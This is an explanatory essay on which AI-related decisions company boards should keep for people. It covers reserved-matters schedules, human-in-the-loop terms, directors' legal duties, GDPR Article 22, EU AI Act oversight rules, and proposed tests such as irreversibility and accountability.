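# Which AI-related decisions company boards should reserve for people

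## What it means to reserve a decision for people

A company's shareholders appoint a board of directors to govern it. The directors settle the company's purpose and strategy, choose its chief executive and hold its managers to account. Some directors are executives who run the business full time. The others, called non-executive directors, work part-time and are there largely to question the executives.

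Companies now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems recommend, make and carry out decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to pay a claim or whom to interview for a job. Boards therefore have to decide which decisions to leave to people. A *reserved decision* is one that the company's rules require a person to make, whatever an AI system recommends. Most of the practical difficulty is in deciding who that person is and when they get involved, which the definition leaves open.

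### What a board delegates and what it keeps

A board that meets every month or two can't run the company itself, so it delegates. The Chartered Governance Institute's guidance note *Matters reserved for the board* describes a board that controls the business while executives take day-to-day responsibility for it. At the consumer goods company PZ Cussons, for example, the executive directors draft the strategy and budget, then carry them out once the board has approved them, according to the company's *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2026). The chief executive delegates in turn, with less authority at each level down, often using a written table of how much each person may spend or sign for.

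The *matters reserved to the board* are a written list of decisions that directors take themselves and do not delegate to management. In the United Kingdom, an earlier edition of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) governance code for listed companies called for a formal schedule of these matters. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) says only that companies should put the responsibilities of the board, its committees, the chair and the chief executive in writing and publish them. The schedule now appears in the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), which is not mandatory. According to the guidance, a schedule helps the board plan its meetings and makes clear to everyone who is responsible for a decision.

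Moonpig Group's *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2026), from the online greeting-card retailer, runs to twelve headings. Its entries include:

- closing any part of the business that brings in more than 5% of group turnover (clause 1.5);
- setting the limits on what the chief executive, the finance chief and other managers may approve by themselves (3.11);
- large-scale redundancies (4.5);
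- entering or ending a contract worth more than £12 million (7.1);
- the policy on political donations (12.1).

The board reviews the list every year, and in 2024 it raised the money threshold from £10 million to £12 million. The list does not mention AI. Under clause 7.5, changes to contracts for business-critical computer systems go to the board, but no clause covers what such a system may decide once it is running. A catch-all entry covers any other decision likely to have a material impact on the group. This could include a proposal to let software refuse refunds, but only if someone first notices that the proposal is material.

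Often nobody explicitly decides whether a decision should stay with people. A manager with authority to settle small claims can hand the work to software, and the handover looks like a purchase of office equipment. Corporate Board Member's *AI Governance Is A Board-Level Discipline* warns that where a board has not said what must remain human, management sets the boundary through a series of pilots and vendor contracts.

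### Two meanings of "reserved"

The car dealer Vertu Motors reserves any decision to close a dealership for its board (*Matters reserved for the Board*, 2021). Like a merger or a programme of plant closures, such a decision comes up rarely, and the directors read a paper, debate it and then vote. AI may have produced half the analysis in the paper, but the directors make the decision and have legal duties when they do.

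A large bank may refuse thousands of loans in a day, too many for its board to review, but the board can require that a person make each of these decisions. Here "reserved" means reserved for a human, probably a credit officer, rather than for the board.

Under the Irish bank AIB's *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2025), the directors approve the limits on how much risk the bank may take. They also approve guarantees above €100 million, except those that form part of a credit transaction, which go through the bank's credit approval process. The schedule does not specify whether people or software carry out that process. If the directors wanted a person to make every decision to refuse credit, they would have to require it elsewhere, most naturally in the credit policy.

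Readers can easily mistake protection of the first sort for the second. Moonpig's clause on large-scale redundancies requires the directors to decide whether to cut jobs, but it doesn't specify who or what chooses the people to be made redundant.

A board can reserve only part of a class of decisions, such as the *adverse decisions*, which deny someone something or take it away, whether a loan, treatment or a job. An insurer could then let software pay claims on its own but require a person to make any refusal.

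### How much the AI does

Engineers have used scales for decades to describe how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles remotely. Four levels are enough for a board. The table applies them to an insurance claim that looks as if it should be denied.

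| Degree | What the system does | What the claims handler does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Summarises the file and finds the relevant policy terms | Decides |
| Recommends | Proposes a refusal, with reasons | Accepts or changes the proposal before anything takes effect |
| Acts unless vetoed | Refuses, and sends the letter after a day's delay | Watches the queue and can stop a letter |
| Acts alone | Refuses and sends the letter | Nothing, unless the customer complains |

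The first two rows have a *human in the loop*, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person approves it. The third row has a *human on the loop*, meaning that the system acts while a person watches and can step in. If the handler is off sick, refusals pile up unsent with a human in the loop but all go out with a human on the loop.

The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are used less precisely than they sound. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match them to levels of risk, with examples from clinical trials. With a human in the loop, software screens candidates for a trial and a researcher confirms the selection. With a human on the loop, a person supervises software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on those it cannot handle. They add a third term, "human in command", for cases where people keep ultimate authority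 over the system. But their example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects the system's safety predictions, which is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop. A board would do better to write down what happens to a decision if no person acts on it.

The side-effects example also depends on the software detecting hard cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, thinks this is unsafe to assume. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no way to hand the case to a person.

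AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, can work at several of these degrees during one job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades them by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. With the user as approver, the agent works alone for most of the task and stops for approval only in situations specified beforehand. Whoever lists those situations therefore determines which decisions reach the user. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. If they are right, a better model does not move a company down the table unless somebody chooses to move it.

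The same degrees apply to the directors' own work. Lloyds Banking Group uses AI to inform executives. In April 2026, it began using automated tools to analyse and summarise documents for executives preparing for meetings, according to *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026). Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, has gone further, with what Chandler describes as an AI member on its investment committee.

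### Final authority

*Final authority* is the power to settle a decision, held by someone with the information, time and standing to decide otherwise. The person named on the approval form does not necessarily have it. The EDPS describes two British cases that show how this authority can be lacking.

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A company could truthfully say that people were involved in a decision even if those people seldom overruled the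 algorithm or had no power to do so.

Regulators also consider whether the human reviewer has any real influence. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the EU guidance that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies machine-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives an idea of what real authority involves. The reviewer gets a plain-language account of the reasoning behind each decision, has a maximum workload for each shift, and works under a job description that expressly allows overriding the system. The checklist is a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a legal test, but little in it applies only to public bodies.

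### Deciding the rule, the case or the appeal

A householder files an insurance claim for a floor ruined by a leaking pipe. The policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. The insurer's system classifies the leak as slow, based on photographs and the plumber's invoice, and refuses the claim. A person could have been involved at any of three points. People could have set the *rule* by deciding what counts as a slow leak and what evidence is enough to show one. A claims handler could have decided the *case* by reviewing the file before the refusal was sent. Or a person could hear an *appeal* after the householder objects.

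Some invented figures show how far apart these are. Suppose the insurer refuses 20,000 claims a year and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong.

Having people decide every case at twenty minutes a file takes about 6,700 hours a year, or roughly four full-time handlers, and slows down every refusal. In return, someone reviews each of the 1,000 wrong refusals and could stop it, though they may not.

Appeals take much less staff time. If 1,000 customers appeal and each appeal takes an hour, one handler could hear them all in about seven months. But an appeal helps only the customers who make one. If one in ten of the 1,000 wrongly refused customers appeals, 900 wrong refusals stand, even if the handler never makes a mistake. Customers who win their appeals still have to live with a ruined floor while they wait.

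Setting the rule might take six people a week, or about 240 hours, and it protects against repeated errors. Suppose 600 of the wrong refusals come from a single bad instruction, which treats any staining on floorboards as proof of a slow leak. Correcting the instruction fixes all 600 at once, though a handler following the same instruction would have refused most of them too. The other 400 come from misread invoices and unusual circumstances, and the people who set the rule will never see those cases.

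Human involvement at one point of decision does not replace involvement at another, and a company can reserve more than one for people. It might have people set the rule, let the system refuse small claims, send refusals above a certain sum to a handler, and allow every customer to appeal. Appeals can also help correct the rule, since a run of complaints about stained floorboards would expose the bad instruction. The EDPS lists accessible appeals alongside review by operators, and adds that customers' reports should feed into updates of the system. Directors will nearly always be working on the rule, as AIB's do when they approve risk limits. A policy stating that "a human decides" is of little use to a customer unless it specifies whether people set the rule, decide individual claims or hear appeals.

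### How far boards have got

*Board Value Index Summer 2026* (Board Intelligence, 2026) surveyed 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs at companies with revenues above £50 million in the UK, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. According to *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (2026), by Jørgensen of Board Intelligence and Marlen Heide of the World Economic Forum, 49% of directors in the survey are actively reviewing which board decisions should remain human-led. The survey needs careful reading because Board Intelligence sells software and advice to boards, so it gains when they feel behind.

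Chandler reports that a further 34% had discussed the subject without proposing any change, and 15% had discussed it and left any action to management. The company's own announcement, *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026), leads with 84% of boards debating which decisions should stay human-led. Allowing for rounding, that looks like the 49% and the 34% added together. The 49% is the better guide to how many boards are doing anything, though it counts boards that are still reviewing the question.

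Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, published the second survey, *Board use of AI* (2026), in July with the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association. The survey ran in March and April among the Society's members. Respondents were mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, from 92 public and 14 private companies, so most were describing boards they did not sit on. Of the public companies that answered the question, 51% had no policy, guidance or governance practice on directors' use of AI in board work, compared with 73% of the private companies (8 of 11). Only 8% of the public companies had set any expectation that a person would review or check what the AI produced. Among public-company respondents, 71% did not know whether their directors had used AI for meetings in the previous six months.

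Deloitte asked how directors use AI in their own work. The Board Value Index question, as both Jørgensen and Chandler describe it, was about decisions made in the boardroom. The figures therefore concern mergers and strategy, and they don't show how many boards have decided who may refuse a loan or an insurance claim.

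## What the law already reserves for people

A board listing reserved decisions should first know which ones it cannot legally delegate. Company law covers the decisions directors take themselves. In Europe, data protection law and the EU's AI Act cover many decisions companies take about individuals, such as loan applicants and employees.

### Why directors have to be people

Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, notes in *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* that only an individual aged 18 or over can become a company director in Australia. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. German law has the same requirement for the management board. The UK lets one company sit on another's board if at least one director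 is an individual, a rule that Bana and Julka (2026) cite in *The rise of AI board members*. An AI system still can't be a director there, because it has no legal personality.

Personal liability explains much of this. A court can order a director to pay compensation, or ban the director from running companies. Bell asks how anyone could hold a bot to account in the same way, and whether liability would fall instead on its supplier, the company using it, or both.

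### Delegating without abdicating

Section 141(a) of Delaware's company statute places a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board. Directors can delegate work but remain responsible for it. The Delaware Supreme Court considered the limits of delegation in *Grimes v Donald* (1996). The chief executive of DSC Communications had a contract that entitled him to large payments if the board interfered unreasonably with his running of the company. A shareholder argued that the directors had abdicated, since they could no longer afford to overrule him. The court agreed that directors cannot contract away their core duties, but it rejected the claim, reasoning that a decision is not an abdication just because it limits the board's future freedom. By the same reasoning, a board can probably sign an AI contract that is expensive to leave, but it probably cannot pass a resolution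 binding the directors to follow whatever the system recommends.

Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They may still take advice, and the English law firm Stevens & Bolton sees nothing wrong with them using secure, private AI platforms for board work, as long as the AI does not make the decision. In the 2013 English case *Madoff Securities v Raven*, the judge held that directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague bamboozle them into giving up their responsibilities altogether. Bell thinks an AI system's apparent self-confidence could have the same effect.

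German courts expect directors to test the advice they receive. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, describes a case in which a management board raised capital using a structure that turned out to be illegal. The managers had relied on advice from a member of their supervisory board, who was a partner in the law firm working on the deal. The court rejected this defence because even directors with no legal training had to check that the advice was plausible, given what they knew of the business.

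The 1980 South African judgment *Fisheries Development Corporation v Jorgensen* allows directors to rely on information once they have given it due consideration. Press Portal's *AI in the boardroom - the personal liability of the board* (2026) applies this to AI advice and concludes that an "AI Director" cannot replace the directors' own discretion. South Africa's King V Code, which took effect for financial years starting in 2026, also leaves a board accountable for what it delegates, but it is a governance code and does not have the force of statute.

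Australian law restricts delegation most explicitly. Directors may delegate a power to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person". An AI system is none of these, so Bell concludes that directors have no power to delegate to one. They can still delegate to a manager who uses AI, but Bell asks whether they have in substance delegated to the AI system if the manager only passes on its output.

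These rules apply to powers that belong to the directors, so they don't prevent a company from automating its refunds. Bell distinguishes the directors' own use of AI from the company's use of it in day-to-day operations.

### The business judgment rule

Under the *business judgment rule*, a court will generally not second-guess an honest and informed business decision, such as buying a competitor, just because it turned out badly. In the US, courts presume that directors met their duty of care. Germany has a similar rule, but Langenbucher notes that directors there bear the burden of proof and that courts expect them to gather far more information.

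In Australia the protection applies only if the director acted in good faith for a proper purpose, had no material personal interest, became informed to the extent they reasonably believed appropriate, and rationally believed the decision was in the company's best interests.

Suppose an AI system recommended the purchase and the directors approved it without discussion. For the protection to apply, Australian courts have required directors to make a conscious decision and to have some arguable reasoning for believing it was right. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted a bot's recommendation could meet these requirements. If nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its answer, the director may have no reasoning to show the court. Without the protection, the director could still win the case, but the court would examine how carefully the director had acted.

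Directors also have some protection when they rely on other people's work. In Delaware, section 141(e) covers good-faith reliance on officers, employees and carefully selected experts. The Australian equivalent covers information from employees, professional advisers and fellow directors, if the director has assessed it independently. Lawmakers wrote both provisions with human advisers in mind. The American law firm Goodwin (2026) advises that untested AI output is no substitute for a board's independent judgement.

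Ignoring AI could also become risky. Bell discusses the scholars Patrick O'Malley and Andrew Godwin, who suggest that the duty to be informed may come to require directors to use AI, particularly when a decision depends on large amounts of data. Bell is wary of going that far, and argues that a board should ask whether it has enough reliable information to decide rather than whether it has consulted everything available.

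A Delaware case shows what can go wrong when a chief executive relies on a chatbot for advice. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. According to Bell's account of *Fortis Advisors v Krafton*, the company's lawyers warned that dismissing key employees would not remove the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. The chief executive consulted ChatGPT and followed most of its recommendations. The court found that Krafton had breached the agreement, and the chatbot's answers became evidence at the trial. The claim was for breach of contract, so the court did not have to decide whether the chief executive had breached his duties as a director.

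### ASIC v Bekier

The first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI came in 2026, in a case about money-laundering risks at the casino operator Star Entertainment. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, had sued former directors and executives over their handling of those risks. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* reports that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, breached their duties. The court cleared all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC decided not to appeal that result.

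AI came up because of the board papers. The directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived minutes before it began. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge, Michael Lee, criticized this argument because a board can and must control the information it receives. He was also scathing about the papers, which he compared to "an electronic publishing project".

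Lee accepted that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings, and he thought "principled and transparent" use of new technology could help with overlong papers. But he called analysing and understanding management's information "a core function of a board", as quoted in *AI and board reporting* from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). In his view, directors might change how they read the material but would still have to understand it.

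He criticised secrecy, and *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) quotes him objecting to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries that no agreed policy governs. Lee recommended that boards discuss any use of AI and adopt a formal policy. Nobody in the case was on trial for using AI, so his remarks are guidance rather than a binding ruling. But they suggest that a court would look for a policy the whole board had agreed and evidence that the directors had understood the papers.

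Another part of the judgment may matter more for reserved decisions. Directors can normally rely on management without checking everything, but they must examine important matters within the board's responsibilities themselves. Bell suggests that a company's use of AI in making decisions might be such a matter. If courts agree, a board could not leave it to managers to choose which decisions the software makes.

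Lee returned to the subject that August in a lecture, *All the Right Notes* (Lee, 2026). He argued that AI should not make decisions whose legitimacy depends on human judgement, but that it makes equally little sense to pay people to do work that involves no such judgement. He was speaking about courts and did not say which board decisions belong in which group.

### Whether approving a recommendation is enough

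Legal scholars disagree about what a director has to do for an AI-assisted decision to count as the director's own. Langenbucher gives the example of a board that uses an AI system to forecast its company's share price before listing it on the stock market. The forecast might draw on the number of coffee shops around the exchange. Directors could ask a human expert why that should matter, but they might get no useful answer from an opaque model. Even if the model's variables are revealed, they could look convincing while the mistake lies elsewhere. Langenbucher therefore thinks neither the rules for spreadsheets nor the rules for experts fit such systems.

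The contrast is less sharp now that a director can ask a chatbot such questions and get a fluent answer. But the answer may not describe what produced the forecast.

Langenbucher thinks how much this matters depends on the decision. If AI suggests a promising antibiotic, the board can treat the chance of error as one more business risk and invest, and the decision is still clearly the board's. It is much less clear that directors make their own decision when they have misgivings about a potential new colleague but choose the candidate because they assume the AI knows better. Langenbucher leaves that case open, and argues that the law needs a new account of how boards decide before anyone rewrites the rules.

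In *AI and Strategic Decisions*, Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026) object to relying on a human in the loop for strategic decisions. They argue that EU rules treat AI as a product whose safety is monitored by a person, who watches the output for signs of harm and can reject it or stop the system. That makes sense for a system that might wrongly refuse someone a loan. But a merger involves so much discretion and so many unknowns that the overseer has no obvious standard to check the answer against, and may also be overloaded. They want rules that cover how people and software work together throughout the decision. For a board, this implies that having a person sign off on a strategy the software has already chosen doesn't achieve much.

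Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that judges defer to directors on the assumption that directors make their decisions themselves. In their view, deference is still justified when AI informs human judgement, but not when it replaces it, because the business judgment rule would then protect directors who had abdicated their role. They also warn that the paperwork required by AI regulation could become a ritual that replaces judgement. Signed checklists would not satisfy them unless the file also showed where the directors had questioned the AI's output.

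Zhaoyi Li makes the opposing case in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), which proposes AI systems as independent directors alongside human ones. Independent directors are supposed to supervise management, but they have limited time and may not be very independent of the people they supervise. Bana and Julka describe a related problem: boards get nearly all their information from the executives they oversee. Martin Petrin, another scholar whom Bell quotes, expects AI eventually to replace the board, with a single system managing the company.

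Li identifies a real weakness in boards, but it is a better reason to give directors their own source of analysis than to give software a vote. An AI director would be only as independent as the people who chose and configured it, and in most companies those people report to management. Someone would also have to define the company's best interests for the system. Bell points out that those interests could mean shareholder returns alone or something broader, and deciding between them is a large part of a director's job.

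### What AI "board members" actually do

Several organisations have announced AI board members, but the title usually describes an adviser or a piece of software. The table lists the main examples given by Bell and by Bana and Julka.

| System | Organisation | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL (2014) | Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm | Observer, according to Bell; voting member, according to Bana and Julka |
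| Aiden Insight (2024) | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi | Observer without a vote |
| Alice Ing (2024) | Real Estate Institute of New South Wales | Adviser to the board |
| AI Board Member (2026) | Diligent, which sells it to other companies' boards | Prepares directors for meetings, identifies risks and tracks actions |
| Unnamed system (2025) | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund | Independent board member with a vote |

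The Kazakh system is the only one in the table whose reported vote is undisputed. That report needs some caution, because Bana and Julka also credit VITAL with voting rights, while Bell, drawing on earlier research, describes VITAL as an observer without them. Even if the Kazakh system does vote, its single vote is decisive only when the other directors are evenly split, so having a vote doesn't show how much it influences the fund's decisions.

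VITAL shows that a system can have power without a vote. The firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to make any investment that VITAL did not corroborate. Bell considers this essentially a veto, and finds it hard to reconcile with directors making decisions together. A board that wants to keep final authority should therefore consider both who votes and what it has agreed to do with a system's output.

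### Decisions about individuals

Company law has few rules on decisions such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Mozzarelli and Schneider note that the EU's Court of Justice, in its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, read this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects.

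The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

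Article 22 therefore by default requires a person to decide the case, but it often allows a company to automate the decision and have a person review it on appeal. Under the EU guidance mentioned earlier, a token approval does not satisfy the requirement.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with new provisions, in force since February 2026. Companies may now generally let software make significant decisions by itself, as long as they tell people about the decision, let them give their views and contest it, and have a person intervene on request. Tighter limits still apply when the decision uses sensitive data. The law treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so a token approval would not count as human involvement in the UK either.

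A lender operating in both countries could therefore have human reviewers make all refusals in France but handle only appeals in Britain. It could also apply the French arrangement everywhere, but it would need to employ more reviewers.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to the risk they pose, and requires human oversight of those it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses covers eight areas:

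- biometrics, such as identifying people remotely by their faces;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- education, including admissions and marking;
- employment, including recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers;
- essential services, including credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, public benefits and the triage of emergency patients;
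- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- courts and democratic processes, including systems intended to influence how people vote.

AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. A system on the list can be exempt from this classification if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

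None of this generally requires a person to approve each decision. Mozzarelli and Schneider point out that Article 14 of the AI Act is compatible with a fully automated process, and that lawmakers dropped a proposed principle against leaving decisions exclusively to AI. It can therefore be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to intervene. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If a bank automates refusals, having a supervisor monitor the system may satisfy the AI Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR still requires a person to decide the case unless an exception applies.

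As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Guidance written before that agreement may still give the old dates. Article 22 already applies, so the delay doesn't exempt companies from it when they automate significant decisions about people.

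### What this leaves to the board

Many harmful decisions fall outside all these rules. Suppose a supermarket's software ends a contract with a small bakery that makes most of its sales to the supermarket. If the bakery is a company, Article 22 does not protect it, because the GDPR protects only people. Choosing suppliers is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the contract is too small to reach the supermarket's board. No general rule requires a person to be involved in the decision, even if it closes the bakery.

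The directors also have choices where the law does apply. They can choose whether to use the exceptions in Article 22. They can require a caseworker to approve every refusal, although having a supervisor monitor the system on a screen would satisfy the AI Act. They can assign British appeals to the person who would have decided the case in France, or to someone more senior. The law requires the directors themselves to be human, but they can decide how much of the analysis to do themselves before they vote.

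## The tests proposed for drawing the line

Where the law leaves the choice open, directors need another way to decide which decisions to reserve for people. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, mostly for government decisions such as refusing benefits or setting bail. A board therefore has to check whether the reasoning also applies to a company, since customers don't elect its directors but can often go elsewhere.

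A bank's decision to freeze an account shows how the tests can conflict. Suppose that at eleven on a Friday night a self-employed electrician sends £8,600 to a supplier she has not paid before. The bank's system classifies the payment as a likely account takeover and freezes the account. If the system is right, a few minutes' delay would have let the money disappear. If it is wrong, the electrician can't pay her assistant on Saturday and her card fails at the petrol station. The need for speed is a reason to let the system decide, but the possible harm to the customer is a reason to leave the decision to a person.

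### Severity and irreversibility

Under the simplest test, people make any decision that would do severe or lasting damage if it were wrong. Such a decision is called a *go/no-go decision* when the choice is whether to proceed or stop, as with restarting a damaged reactor. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes irreversible consequences among its criteria for decisions that governments must not leave to AI. A person has to review these decisions before they take effect, because an appeal can correct a wrongly refused refund but can't restore a house demolished by mistake.

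Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws a related idea from American administrative law. Congress must be extremely explicit if it wants an agency to decide a "major question". Caputo suggests that people might similarly have to design the most important mechanisms for governing AI, such as critical risk thresholds, or at least closely instruct and oversee the AI that does. The rule suits companies because boards, like Congress, delegate to people who know more than they do. Under a corporate version, a manager would need the board's written agreement before handing a severe decision to software. This would include decisions handed over unannounced through pilots and vendor contracts.

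The test of reserving high-stakes decisions for people fails when delay is dangerous. A chemical plant's safety system closes a valve as soon as the pressure gets too high, because an operator who stopped to think might be too late. Here, the high stakes are the reason to leave the decision to the machine.

The electrician's bank has the same difficulty. It can lift a freeze, but it may never recover money sent to a criminal, so irreversibility favours an immediate automatic freeze. As the hours pass, though, the freeze does damage the bank can't fully undo, such as a lost job or an unpaid assistant. The directors have to compare the harm from both kinds of mistake, including waiting, and the better choice changes between the first minute and the second day.

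### Effect on basic rights

Another approach reserves decisions that affect people's fundamental rights, or treats a human decision as a right in itself. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces the second idea to a 1978 French law that banned certain decisions about human conduct based solely on automated profiling. European data protection law took up the idea, and a 2021 Chinese law lets people reject some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An African Union convention containing the right came into force in 2023. *The right to human decision* adds that Canada, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some form of the right.

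Lawmakers have given many reasons for a right to a human decision, including the fear of arbitrary or discriminatory decisions for which nobody is accountable. They also think judging people by their "data shadows" is an affront to dignity. Shany thinks this right is becoming a human right, which everyone would have and nobody could lose. States would then also have to protect people from companies that infringed it, so this argument applies to business more directly than most.

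The argument for a right to a human decision is easier to accept as a forecast that the right will be recognized than as a justification for it. Shany (2023) calls the criteria for new human rights "mostly descriptive", since they record how earlier rights won recognition. The idea that nobody can lose the right also fits badly with Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets people consent to an automated decision.

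Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, makes the fullest case against such a right, concentrating on decisions by the state. Huq examines four possible grounds for it: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right. Huq also considers dignity too vague to settle the matter, since one survey found the US Supreme Court using the word in five senses. A machine might protect dignity better, because people claiming welfare may find software less humiliating to deal with than an official. Huq tentatively proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, meaning one made by a system that does not rely on flawed training data and meets the usual standards of its industry.

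A board using this test needs to know which rights count. Engin and colleagues leave that to existing constitutional and human rights traditions, but include only rights whose violation can't be adequately remedied afterwards. The freeze affects the electrician's property and livelihood. But if a criminal really has taken over the account, she loses the same property when the bank fails to freeze it. The test shows that the bank should take the decision seriously, but not who should make it at eleven at night.

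### Conflicts of values with no agreed answer

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in 1976 that some work should stay with people however good computers became. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. According to Ponce Solé's *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum wanted society to agree not to replace people with machines in work that benefits from wisdom and empathy. His examples were judges, soldiers, police officers, therapists, carers for the elderly and customer service representatives, though companies have since given much of the customer service work to chatbots.

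Ponce Solé, a Spanish administrative lawyer, proposes a "reserve of humanity" for public authorities. It covers discretionary decisions, in which an official may choose between several lawful outcomes. AI could assist with these decisions but not make them alone, unless parliament had authorised an exception. German law already has a similar rule, under which an authority may fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion.

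Ponce Solé argues that a program that follows fixed rules would remove the discretion that lawmakers meant the official to use, and that full automation would deny people their right to a hearing. Ponce Solé adds that statistical systems have no empathy and cannot perform *abduction*, which means proposing a hypothesis to explain an observation, such as a light going out. The point about abduction is now weaker, because diagnosing an illness means finding what would explain the symptoms, and Caputo notes that AI systems can do it better than many doctors. The objection about fixed rules is stronger because it depends on what lawmakers intended, but it doesn't apply to most companies, since a shop, for example, is usually free to adopt a rigid refund policy.

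Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, objects that discretion covers many choices with little moral content. Discretion is therefore a poor guide to where values conflict. For example, officials have discretion over which fruit sellers to inspect and how to allocate transport staff, and they decide by looking for patterns, as software does. Covilla would let AI make some of these choices, subject to a duty of care, a duty to give reasons, and review by the courts.

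At the bank, the conflict of values is in the threshold for freezing an account. Suppose the system could be set in two ways:

| Setting | Accounts frozen each month | Frauds stopped | Innocent customers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Aggressive | 3,000 | 600 | 2,400 |

Moving to the aggressive setting stops 200 more frauds and freezes 1,800 more innocent customers, or nine for every extra fraud stopped. No calculation can settle whether stopping those frauds justifies freezing those customers. The bank faces a similar choice about fairness between groups. It could try to freeze the same share of innocent customers in each group, or to make a freeze equally likely to be mistaken in every group. Huq points out that equalising one such measure makes another unequal, so somebody has to choose between them.

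The bank makes both choices when it sets the rule, perhaps once a quarter. The electrician's own case depends on whether she sent the money, which is a question of fact and not a dilemma of this kind.

### Someone who can be sanctioned

Weizenbaum and Ponce Solé both relied on people having some ability that machines lack. Engin and colleagues avoid this, and say that the debate over whether human judgement is superior is unresolved. Their argument runs as follows:

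1. Whoever exercises authority must be accountable for it, which means that others can punish, remove or overrule them.
2. That authority must trace back, through an unbroken chain of authorisation, to the people it governs.
3. Authorisation is a relationship between human beings, so a chain that ends in software has not been traced to anyone.

They conclude that a person must take part directly in making some decisions, however capable the system is. This *Non-Delegable Core*, as they call it, covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the results later would not be enough.

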